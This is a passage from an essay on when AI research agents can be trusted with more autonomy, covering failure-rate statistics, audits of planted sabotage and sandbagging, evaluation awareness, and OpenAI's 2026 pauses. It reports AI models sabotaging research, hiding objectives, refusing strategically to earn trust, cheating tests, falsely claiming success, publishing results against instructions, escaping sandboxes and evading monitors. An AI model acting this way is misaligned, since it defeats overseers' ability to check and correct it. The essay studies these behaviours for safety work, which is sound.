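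A much simpler calculation shows why that evidence matters. Suppose a laboratory was 95 percent sure that the old model met the limit and is 80 percent sure that the new one is no worse. If it cautiously assumes that the new model fails whenever either belief is false, it can be only about 76 percent sure that the new model meets the limit. It would need new tests to get back to 95 percent, though perhaps fewer than the first time.

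Changing the agent's tools or tasks also weakens the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

### What testing alone cannot establish

Some limits are so strict that no practical amount of testing can show that a system meets them. Littlewood and Strigini's best-known example is the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t₀* hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

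t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 but only a 9 percent chance of another 10,000. For an even chance of another billion clean hours, the observer must already have seen a billion, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

A laboratory can accumulate hours faster by running many copies of an agent. If the roughly 30,000 agents Anthropic runs at once worked nonstop, they would reach a billion hours in just under four years. But copies of the same model share its flaws, so those hours would be much weaker evidence than a billion independent ones, and someone would still have to check the work.

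Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the test, including whatever judges the outputs, can be trusted. If there is a 1 percent chance that an automated grader cannot detect some kind of sabotage, a million clean results do not reduce that chance.

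Finding and fixing failures also gives diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose only 3.6-fold. A laboratory that trains bad habits out of an agent will probably find the same, with the rarest habits surviving longest.

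Other evidence, such as a sound design or a good record with similar systems, can help. But Littlewood and Strigini found that combining it with test results raises confidence only modestly. An observer who wants to claim a typical time to failure of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must essentially have believed the claim beforehand.

They never set a universal numerical limit on what testing can show, and in 2011 they objected to people citing them as if they had. They suggested, among other things, designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need extremely reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear power did this by never letting designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed to be safer than that also had to have separate safety mechanisms.

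### Raising the bar with the harm

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on what a failure costs. If an agent saves a laboratory an amount *B* on each task and a mistake costs an amount *H*, granting the tier is worthwhile only if

failure rate × H < B

The limit on the failure rate is therefore B/H. Here is how it might work for two tiers, with invented figures:

| | Lower tier | Higher tier |
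|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Runs experiments on small models | Changes the training data of a production model |
| Saving per task | $200 | $1,000 |
| Cost of a mistake | $2,000 | $10 million |
| Highest acceptable failure rate | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Clean, independent tasks needed | 30 | 30,000 |

An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has an expected loss of $2 per task on the lower tier and $10,000 per task on the higher one, so its failure rate is easily low enough for the lower tier but far too high for the higher one.

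The last row of the table is deliberately cautious because it is calculated as if the true failure rate were the upper bound. After 30,000 tasks without a failure, a reasonable best estimate would be closer to one failure in 30,000. A laboratory might use the best estimate for the lower tier, where being wrong would do little harm, and keep the upper bound for the higher tier.

A laboratory is unlikely to have 30,000 independent, carefully checked changes to production training data, but it could reduce the harm that mistakes cause. If a separate check stops nine in ten mistakes before they reach the production model, the expected cost of a mistake falls to $1 million, the acceptable failure rate rises to 1 in 1,000, and the laboratory needs only 3,000 clean tasks.

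This works only if the check stops nine in ten of the agent's own mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may share even more of its blind spots. It could catch nine in ten errors that people planted but far fewer of the agent's own.

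The calculation helps little with an overall safety assessment. Nobody can sensibly estimate how much harm releasing a scheming model would do, and any very large estimate pushes the acceptable failure rate below what tests can establish. A laboratory also makes only a few such assessments a year, so it could not collect even 30 clean ones before replacing the agent.

### When delegation is rational

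Counting failures also assumes that everyone would agree on what a mistake is. An agent might make a choice that is good by its own standards but bad by those of the people relying on it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when a person should let such an agent decide. The answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its *reach*, meaning the options available to it.

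They start with universal delegation, in which the person would be willing to hand over any decision at all. If the person and the agent have the same values, an earlier theorem by Dorst and colleagues shows that universal delegation is rational exactly when the person totally trusts the agent's expectations. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity *X* to be at least *t*, she must expect the same:

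E_person[X | E_agent(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

Herrmann and colleagues extend the analysis to agents whose values may differ from the person's. Universal delegation is rational only if the agent shares every strict preference between actions that the person would have if she learned exactly what the agent believed and wanted. In practice, this requires near-perfect alignment.

The proof shows that the condition is so strict because a single disagreement is enough to rule out universal delegation, provided the possible decisions include one that exposes it. Say that in one situation the agent would choose action *b*, but the person, knowing everything about the agent's beliefs and values, would prefer *a*. We can then construct a decision between two plans whose results differ only in that situation. The agent would pick the plan with *b*, and the person would have done better to choose for herself.

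A tier can exclude such decisions. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a person will get the chance to buy a bet that pays $1 if it rains. She thinks the chance of rain is 50 percent. The agent will forecast either 60 or 40 percent, but she believes it is badly underconfident, and that rain is certain if it forecasts 60 percent and impossible if it forecasts 40.

If the bet costs 50 cents, the agent buys it only when rain is coming, so she earns 25 cents on average by delegating and nothing by deciding alone. If it costs 90 cents, the agent never buys. She would disagree with that choice if she knew the forecast was 60 percent, but she would have refused the bet without the agent, so she loses nothing by delegating. Delegating is at least as good as deciding alone at any price, even though she and the agent don't always agree.

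When the person doesn't know which decisions will come up, Herrmann and colleagues compare expected losses, weighting each possible error by how bad it would be and how likely the decision is to arise. An agent with somewhat different values can still have the lower expected loss if it knows more and serious disagreements are rare. This gives a laboratory a reason to grant autonomy for one kind of work without trusting the agent in general.

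The comparison changes when the agent's available options change. In another of their examples, Alice faces one of three boxes with uncertain payoffs and can open it or leave it. Bob has the same beliefs and values but may also face two boxes that always pay. Their score subtracts expected gains from expected losses, so lower is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob scores −1.57, even though he reasons no better. Access to more options can also do harm if some are much worse. If a laboratory gives an agent internet access or lets it edit production code, the agent faces different decisions, and the failure rate the laboratory measured earlier may no longer apply.

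The model assumes that the person and the agent are ideal reasoners who maximise expected value. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true, especially of neural networks, but argue that opaque, inconsistent systems only make delegation harder. This supports their warning about universal delegation, but it also makes their conclusion about limited contexts less reassuring, because an agent whose preferences shift with its circumstances might not stay acceptable even within a narrow tier.

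When decisions recur and the stakes are low, a person can learn by trial and error whether to delegate. In preliminary simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm settled on the better choice. They caution that this approach becomes less useful as the stakes rise, and recommend estimating the losses in advance for one-off or high-impact decisions. A laboratory would then have to judge the agent's values and accuracy from other evidence, because it has almost no record of such decisions.

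## What do audits and a track record add, and what should take autonomy away?

A score measures one thing chosen in advance, while an auditor looks for whatever else might be wrong. Suppose an agent invents a training method that raises a model's honesty score. An auditor might still find problems that the score doesn't reveal. They might read the agent's logs and find that it ran the experiment nine times and reported only the best run, or talk to the trained model and find that it now insults people.

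An auditor can check the agent for hidden aims or check its research for unsound conclusions. Researchers have tested both kinds of audit by planting problems and asking people or AI agents to find them.

### How often auditors find a planted problem

Many of these exercises follow one that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it and to keep this objective secret. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the objective, as Conmy and colleagues recount.

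AI agents did worse on the same model. The investigator agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found the objective in 13 percent of its runs. It often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis and stopped considering others. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42 percent. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers had developed it on the model they tested it on.

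On the 56 models in AuditBench, Conmy and colleagues' agent found the planted behaviour 35.5 percent of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58 percent with the best tool. On the models hardest to audit, it averaged 22.2 percent across all the tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and one correct guess counted as success. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model would probably do better.

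The agent sometimes had the evidence but misread it. One model became drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. The agent received summaries that described the growing enthusiasm directly, but it attributed this to sycophancy and missed the behaviour.

Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so the benchmark can't measure how often auditors would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. A red team trained two models to sandbag, which means hiding an ability by underperforming on a test, and three decoys with harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had wrongly flagged all three decoys and missed one of the sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models,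 they classified two correctly, slightly fewer than coin tosses would get on average.

That exercise had only one team of auditors and five models, too few to give a reliable detection rate. It did show that fixing the problem was easier than diagnosing it. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been.

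Anthropic's own audit did much better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and prepared two benign versions. The behavioural audit Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then judged all five models correctly within a two-hour limit.

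Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always noted the sabotage, but this evidence got lost among thousands of transcripts showing other odd behaviour. Bowman caught all three saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A laboratory that replaced him with the automated report would have cleared two of them. His record of three out of three is also weak evidence about the next saboteur, since it is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 63 percent.

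*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports the exercise most relevant to automated alignment research, an audit of the research itself. One expert carried out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions, each meant to change the main conclusion. The expert stood in for a future misaligned agent, because current models can't yet do all of this work alone and don't appear to sabotage research of their own accord.

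Twenty-five human auditors examined the projects. For each one they had 90 minutes, the full record of the work, AI assistance and unlimited computing for their own experiments. They knew that each project had a 50 percent chance of being sabotaged. Their median estimate of the chance of sabotage was 54 percent for the sabotaged projects and 40 percent for the honest ones. In random pairs of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the auditor of the sabotaged project gave the higher estimate about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Auditors fully identified a planted problem in only 17 percent of the cases where they could have.

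The best AI auditors probably did better than the humans, although they could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73 percent on the same comparison and fully identified 32 percent of the problems, but the study is small enough that chance could explain its lead. The expert saboteur knew the honest result before starting the sabotaged version, an advantage that a real agent might lack.

### What a clean audit is worth

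These rates determine how far a clean audit should change anyone's mind. If a laboratory thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a project is sabotaged, the chance after a clean audit is

(0.10 × miss rate) / (0.10 × miss rate + 0.90 × (1 − false-alarm rate))

The first two rows below use the human auditors' results at two levels of suspicion, and the last row is an invented good audit:

| Audit | Sabotage caught | False alarms | Chance of sabotage after a clean audit | Chance of sabotage after an accusation |
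|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors accuse at 54 percent suspicion | 51% | 31% | 7.3% | 15% |
| Auditors accuse at 30 percent suspicion | 82% | 73% | 6.9% | 11% |
| Invented good audit | 95% | 5% | 0.6% | 68% |

A clean report from the human auditors barely lowers the estimated chance of sabotage. Making the auditors more suspicious hardly helps, because they then accuse most of the honest projects too. Accusations are even weaker evidence when sabotage is rare. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6 percent of the projects that auditors judged more likely than not to be sabotaged would actually have been sabotaged.

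Adding auditors helps less than one might expect. Between three and six people audited each sabotaged project. If all 33 planted problems had been equally hard and the auditors had worked independently, the auditors between them should have fully identified nearly 60 percent of the problems. They actually fully identified 42 percent, and nobody found even part of the answer for another 48 percent. Adding a different kind of auditor, such as an AI model, may help more than adding another person, since GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two problems that every human had missed. But somebody would still have to choose the correct diagnosis from several conflicting ones.

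A ladder that requires a clean audit should also require measuring how often that audit detects planted problems similar to those it is meant to catch. Without that measurement, a clean result could mean either that there are no such problems or that the audit is poor at finding them.

### Bumpers

No single audit is reliable, so in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, Bowman proposes using many and expects some of them to find misalignment if it is there. Developers would train a model as well as they can and audit it at several points with different methods, such as testing its behaviour and examining its internal workings. If an audit found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training far enough to fix it and try again. Once a model passed, they would start using it but keep monitoring it, and look for the cause again if new signs appeared.

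The plan depends on the predictions that the loop will end after a fairly small number of attempts with a model that shows no more warning signs, and that such a model will very probably be aligned. Bowman thinks about half a dozen well-built methods would be enough for early human-level systems, because a model would have to fool all of them at once. He doesn't expect this to last once models are much better than humans at reasoning about AI safety.

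He also says the plan's main weakness is that each time developers retrain a model until it passes the tests, they select slightly for models that can evade them. He thinks developers might repeat this loop thousands of times without much harm if the audits are excellent and varied, but even a handful of attempts could go wrong if they have only two or three audit methods.

The danger also depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose the audits catch 80 percent of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. If training produces a misaligned model one time in five, a model that passes has about a 5 percent chance of being misaligned. If training produces one nine times in ten, the chance is 64 percent. The developer doesn't know which rate applies, but if attempts are independent, five failed audits in a row are more than 1,800 times as likely at the higher rate. A pass on the sixth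 attempt should therefore reassure the developer much less than a pass on the first. Bowman says that developers who keep failing in the same way should change their plans, and a ladder could make this a rule by limiting the number of attempts in advance.

The evidence since then only partly supports his central premise, that developers can detect dangerous misalignment. Anthropic's audit caught models that didn't hide, while auditors did badly in the exercises with determined red teams. Those red teams may have made their models harder to catch than a model whose misalignment arises by accident. But a planted behaviour is narrow and may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually throughout training.

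### Models that recognise tests

When we rely on scores and audits, we assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would at work. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, weakens that assumption.

Treutlein and colleagues trained models to sabotage. In a simulated conversation, an employee pressed one of them to release another AI system without authorisation. The model wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a trap, and that refusing might build trust and earn it more autonomy for later sabotage. It then refused. A test that scored only actions would have counted the refusal as good behaviour, which on a ladder could count towards more autonomy. Because this model was trained to sabotage, the example doesn't show that ordinary models reason this way.

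In its 2026 system cards, which report its tests of new models, Anthropic describes several models that showed awareness of being tested. It found "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in Claude Opus 4.8, even though the model scored better than its predecessor on most alignment measures. It reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. Its findings for Claude Mythos 5 are more worrying, because the model's awareness is significant and the model does not always put it into words, so an auditor who reads its reasoning would miss the cases where it doesn't.

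Researchers can look in a model's internal activity for unstated awareness that it is being tested. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview and found that in about 29 percent of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test.

If those 29 percent were a random sample, the effect on scores would be small. A model that misbehaved in 1 percent of real situations, but never when it suspected a test, would appear to misbehave in 0.71 percent of situations. But the clearest cases of Mythos Preview mentioning testing came mainly from the most extreme scenarios, such as being told that a misaligned AI had stolen it. Auditors use such scenarios to look for the worst behaviour, so the scores for that behaviour may be the most distorted.

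Anthropic also checked whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. When it suppressed the internal representations linked to this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions. The model may behave worse when it thinks a situation is real. Anthropic suggests instead that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises attempts to misuse it, and that this would also happen in real use. Zvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it shouldn't be very hard to find out which explanation is right.

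More realistic audits are a partial remedy. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real system prompts, tools and codebases. Their measure of how well its transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the artificial setting had not been suppressing cheating, but it is only weak evidence about rarer and more serious behaviour.

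The essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and that the AI evaluators, which come largely from the same model family as Opus 4.8, may share its blind spots. It argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

### Tests borrowed from hiring

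A track record avoids part of this problem because it comes from real work. But a new model, unlike an experienced job applicant, has none. Clymer suggests three substitutes, modelled on how employers choose staff.

In an *interview*, experts talk to the agent about research and see how it reasons and responds to objections. Clymer expects interviews to influence people a lot, because the most capable people he knows are also impressive in conversation. Interviews take only a few hours of expert time, but they mostly test whether an agent can discuss research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had sensible initial ideas but then did poor research, so they might well have passed an interview.

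In a *work test*, the agent takes part in the laboratory's ordinary work for a while, and the laboratory observes how much people still contribute and how often they simply accept the agent's suggestions. The test uses real tasks and takes little extra effort, since the laboratory wants the work done anyway. But it covers only short periods, and people may accept bad suggestions. The human auditors did poorly even though they had 90 minutes per project and were looking for sabotage, which suggests that ordinary reviewers would miss a good deal.

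The third substitute is for the applicant's CV. The developer removes recent research from the training data, such as all machine-learning research from 2024 and 2025, and asks the agent to make progress from there. If the agent reaches many of the same results much faster than people did, this is some evidence that it can manage long projects. Clymer expects developers to run only a few of these tests because they could be very expensive.

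Rediscovery has other difficulties. Properly removing two years of research from the training data means training a separate model, so the laboratory would be testing a related model rather than the agent it wants to promote. Later writing may reveal the missing results. An agent that pursued a different but equally good direction would look like a failure unless experts judged its work separately, which could take months.

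All three tests are about ability, so an agent that hid its aims could do well on every one of them.

### What a new model inherits

A laboratory that replaces an agent has reason to be cautious about giving the new model the old one's tier, because a newer model from the same developer can have flaws that its predecessor didn't. Anthropic reports in two of the system cards that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview in tests of aligned behaviour, and that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but slightly worse on a few.

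A good record can also come from a lack of ability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, they stopped and went back to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes found a way around the limits. The earlier models had a clean record partly because they gave up, so their record didn't show what a more persistent model would do.

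A laboratory could safely reuse an old model's failures as tests for its successor, but the old model's successes should count for much less. Each incident in the old model's logs is a situation in which an agent actually went wrong, and the laboratory can put the new model in the same situation. The laboratory can also keep what it has learned about its reviewers and monitors, such as how many planted errors they catch, provided it checks that the new model's errors are no harder to spot.

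### How OpenAI took autonomy away in 2026

OpenAI's long-horizon model is also the best-documented case of a laboratory withdrawing an agent's autonomy and later restoring it. OpenAI paused access to the model after noticing behaviour during limited internal use that its existing tests had missed. For instance, the model published a result on a public website after its user had told it to share the result only inside the company.

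It then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI says the actions they missed were all of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, and in the several weeks from then to 20 July it saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

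This is a sensible sequence, but the replay is weak evidence for restoring autonomy. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the safeguards should do better on them than on new incidents. OpenAI did not publish how many situations it replayed or what counted as a pass. The replay also mainly tested whether the monitor could catch the model, so a laboratory that relies on the result has to keep the monitor in place.

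The next withdrawals were broader. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for strengthening OpenAI's safeguards: this incident, and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

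In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* lists the changes OpenAI announced, including stronger isolation, continuous security testing and more monitoring of models' reasoning during long sessions. These measures apply during training as well as use. An agent can do harm during training, but the rules for its tier usually take effect only when it starts work.

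The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI cut off internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of this on 23 October, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

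OpenAI said in a statement quoted by The Tribune that its tests had found no way for agents to reach the internet that was both easy and invisible to its monitors. This is a modest standard, since there could still be difficult routes, or routes that the monitors would notice. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

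In the September case, the published reasons for resuming were almost entirely about containment. OpenAI had better evidence that its models could not get out, but it did not publish evidence that they had become less inclined to try. This may be enough for a tier that keeps an agent offline, but not for one where people rely on the agent's conclusions, because a sandbox can't stop it from writing a misleading report.

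### What should trigger a demotion

A ladder needs a quick way to stop an agent on suspicion, and a separate process for deciding whether the agent loses its tier. Most alarms will be false if serious misbehaviour is rare, so automatic demotion after every alarm would soon leave a laboratory with no agents on the higher tiers. Pausing one session causes little disruption. OpenAI's monitor does this, but it lets the user decide whether to continue, and the user usually wants the work finished. Serious alarms should go to somebody with no stake in the project.

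Once someone has confirmed what happened, the response should depend on the kind of failure. For ordinary mistakes, such as coding errors, it should set a limit on the rate. An agent that deceives a reviewer or deliberately gets around a restriction should lose its tier the first time, even after thousands of clean tasks. Its record is then weaker evidence, because it depends on the judgment of reviewers and monitors that the agent has shown it is willing to evade.

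When a laboratory demotes an agent, it should also recheck the agent's finished work. If the agent misled a reviewer in October, the laboratory needs to recheck what it accepted from the agent in September, starting with results that other research relies on. It should also demote every copy of the model, and any other model that may share the flaw.

To regain the tier, an agent should have to pass a test that includes situations the laboratory did not use when it fixed the problem, with a pass mark chosen beforehand. Researchers also need to be able to report an incident without fearing for their deadlines. If a team loses its best agent for a month whenever it reports one, some incidents will go unreported.

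Demotion has one clear advantage over the pauses of 2026. A paused agent produces no new evidence, so the decision to bring it back has to rest on tests. An agent on a lower tier, working offline while a person reads its code, keeps adding to the record the laboratory needs to decide whether to trust it again.

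## Does success on checkable work justify trust on work nobody can check?

An agent on a low tier builds its record mostly on work that people can check, such as code and benchmark scores. On the top tiers it would do work that people can't check, such as deciding what all the evidence implies about the next model. A laboratory that promotes the agent to a top tier because of that record assumes that its reliability carries over. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it may not, even if the agent has no hidden aims.

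Bowkis and colleagues worry about *undetected systematic errors* in automated alignment research, where the research looks convincing and the overall safety assessment estimates a low risk, but both are wrong. They set aside two more familiar ways for the research to fail. A scheming agent could sabotage the work, or nobody might find a way to align the next model, in which case people would at least know that they had failed.

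### How honest agents could mislead

Researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and readings of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much each proxy reveals. For example, a model might give honest answers to 98 percent of questions whose answers the researchers know, but that score doesn't settle whether it would be honest about things they don't know.

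People are often bad at judging work they can't check. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that light supposedly travelled through, without good evidence for it. Later experiments usually expose mistakes like this, though more slowly in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, an overconfident assessment might not come to light until a misaligned model is released.

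This premise applies much more to future models than to current ones. OpenAI discovered its long-horizon model's unwanted behavior by using the model, and had time to respond. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down their intentions or act in obviously deceptive ways. Their argument depends on there being a point at which the first serious mistake is too damaging to learn from, and nobody knows how far away that point is.

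The next premise is that agents' errors will be concentrated where reviewers miss them. Suppose a batch of draft papers contains 20 errors. Ten are easy to catch, and reviewers find each with 90% probability. The other ten are hard to catch, and reviewers find each with only 10% probability. After review, about one easy error and nine hard ones remain. If the developer trains the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, the agent is rewarded for the nine hidden errors as well as for the good work. Human authors also want to please reviewers, but training directly changes the agent in response to the verdicts.

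Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. And a way to align superintelligent AI might depend on arguments that humans can't follow.

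Strange mistakes may be easier to notice because they are strange, and a laboratory can add the file name to a checklist once somebody has spotted it. The selection effect is a stronger reason because it follows from training on human approval, whatever the agent is like, and so is harder to escape. There is already some evidence that models will pass off bad work as good. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. People can catch these cases because they know the task is impossible, but they wouldn't have that knowledge on a fuzzy research question.

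### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can also go wrong when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, so if the theory is wrong, they all fail.

They give no figures, but it's easy to see how large the effect could be. Suppose each paper has a 0.9 probability of looking favourable if the model is safe and 0.3 if it isn't. All ten look favourable. If someone starts with even odds and treats the papers as independent, the odds that the model is safe are

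(0.9 / 0.3)¹⁰ = 3¹⁰ ≈ 59,000 to 1

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is false, and that every paper would then look favourable whether or not the model is safe. The odds become

(0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 0.414 / 0.100 ≈ 4 to 1

The chance that the model is unsafe has gone from about 0.002 percent to 19 percent, and no individual paper has changed. The result depends mostly on how much doubt there is about the assumption:

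| Chance that the assumption is false | Odds that the model is safe | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,000 to 1 | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 350 to 1 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 35 to 1 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 4 to 1 | 19% |

More papers of the same kind soon stop helping. With a 10 percent doubt, the odds peak at about 6 to 1 after four favourable papers, then fall to 4 to 1 after ten and 2 to 1 after twenty. A safe model would produce twenty favourable papers in a row only about 12 percent of the time, so a perfect record starts to suggest that the papers would have looked favourable whether or not the model was safe.

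Varying the assumptions helps much more. If five of the ten papers relied on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being false, the odds would be about 38 to 1. An agent that can write a hundred papers a week should therefore spend much of its time testing the assumptions they share, or finding ways to avoid them.

The calculation is optimistic in supposing that someone has identified the assumption and can estimate how doubtful it is. Bowkis and colleagues point out that many dependencies will be unknown. Copies of an agent share weights and training data, reviewers share biases, and a whole field can share a method. Comparing papers in pairs also misses some dependencies. For example, if you toss two fair coins, the first result, the second result, and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third.

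Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so becomes unreliable at the same time.

A laboratory could make the evidence easier to combine by asking an agent to pick out a few key papers, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. Safety engineers sometimes draw networks showing how their pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think this could help. It probably would, but only with dependencies that somebody has thought of.

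### Automating the empirical work first

To address the worry that people can't judge the hardest research, Carlsmith proposes automating experimental work first, then using it to get better at judging the rest.

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work by its output and evaluating it by the process that produced it. For example, a reader can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims or by asking who wrote and reviewed it. When people can't judge an agent's output, they need better evidence about its process, and Carlsmith thinks automated researchers could supply a great deal of that evidence.

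Some of their experiments would test *scalable oversight*, which means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers could run debates on questions with known answers and measure how often a judge who doesn't know the answer beforehand picks the right one. Agents could try thousands of variations and keep those that work.

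Other experiments would study how an agent's behaviour generalises. Suppose people can judge problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not 3. They train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence about how it would do at level 3. Carlsmith thinks huge numbers of such tests could teach researchers a lot about which kinds of training carry over.

Trusting an AI with conceptual work may sound circular, because deciding whether it deserves trust is partly conceptual work. Carlsmith answers that developers don't need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics. He is cautiously optimistic that they can build an automated researcher that safely matches top human experts without needing major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He grants that the safety case would still be partly conceptual, and that he could be wrong about how much conceptual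 work is needed.

The plan assumes that agents aren't scheming, or that developers can detect it if they are, since a schemer could deliberately behave well at levels 1 and 2. It also assumes there is time to run all these experiments before somebody builds something more dangerous. Most importantly, it assumes that what developers learn from checkable questions also applies to work nobody can check.

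Bowkis and colleagues question this last assumption. Suppose the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. As a stand-in, a laboratory trains an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent might learn a good deal about what makes models honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it learns to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether the training worked, the laboratory must either judge the agent's performance on the real task, which it couldn't do in the first place, or have a theory of generalisation good enough to make that check unnecessary.

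They also find scalable oversight incomplete. Breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions helps only if people can answer those questions more reliably. One such question might be how much we can learn about the real model from an experiment on a deliberately flawed one, and experts will disagree about that. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, so somebody has to combine them correctly, as in the example of the ten papers. Existing versions of debate don't do this because they break a claim into steps of a deductive argument.

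Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that other fields have similar problems. Companies want AI that can do biology and invent products, so they will pay for better ways to judge such work. But he notes that a mistake in ordinary AI research usually wastes a training run, whereas a mistake in a safety case could be much harder to undo. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks the difference is deeper, because developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by something like revenue, while measuring progress in alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. On this view, capability research might be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment.

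The order of Carlsmith's plan still seems right, because better evidence about generalisation is useful even if it never becomes conclusive. But the plan's first stage is less advanced than the benchmark results suggest, because experiments on oversight need a researcher who can tell when an experiment was too small to support a conclusion, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested often couldn't.

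### The collapse argument

Irving and colleagues argue that replacing theory entirely with experiments saves less work than it appears to. This approach would mean letting an agent invent an alignment method, testing the method thoroughly, and using it if it passes.

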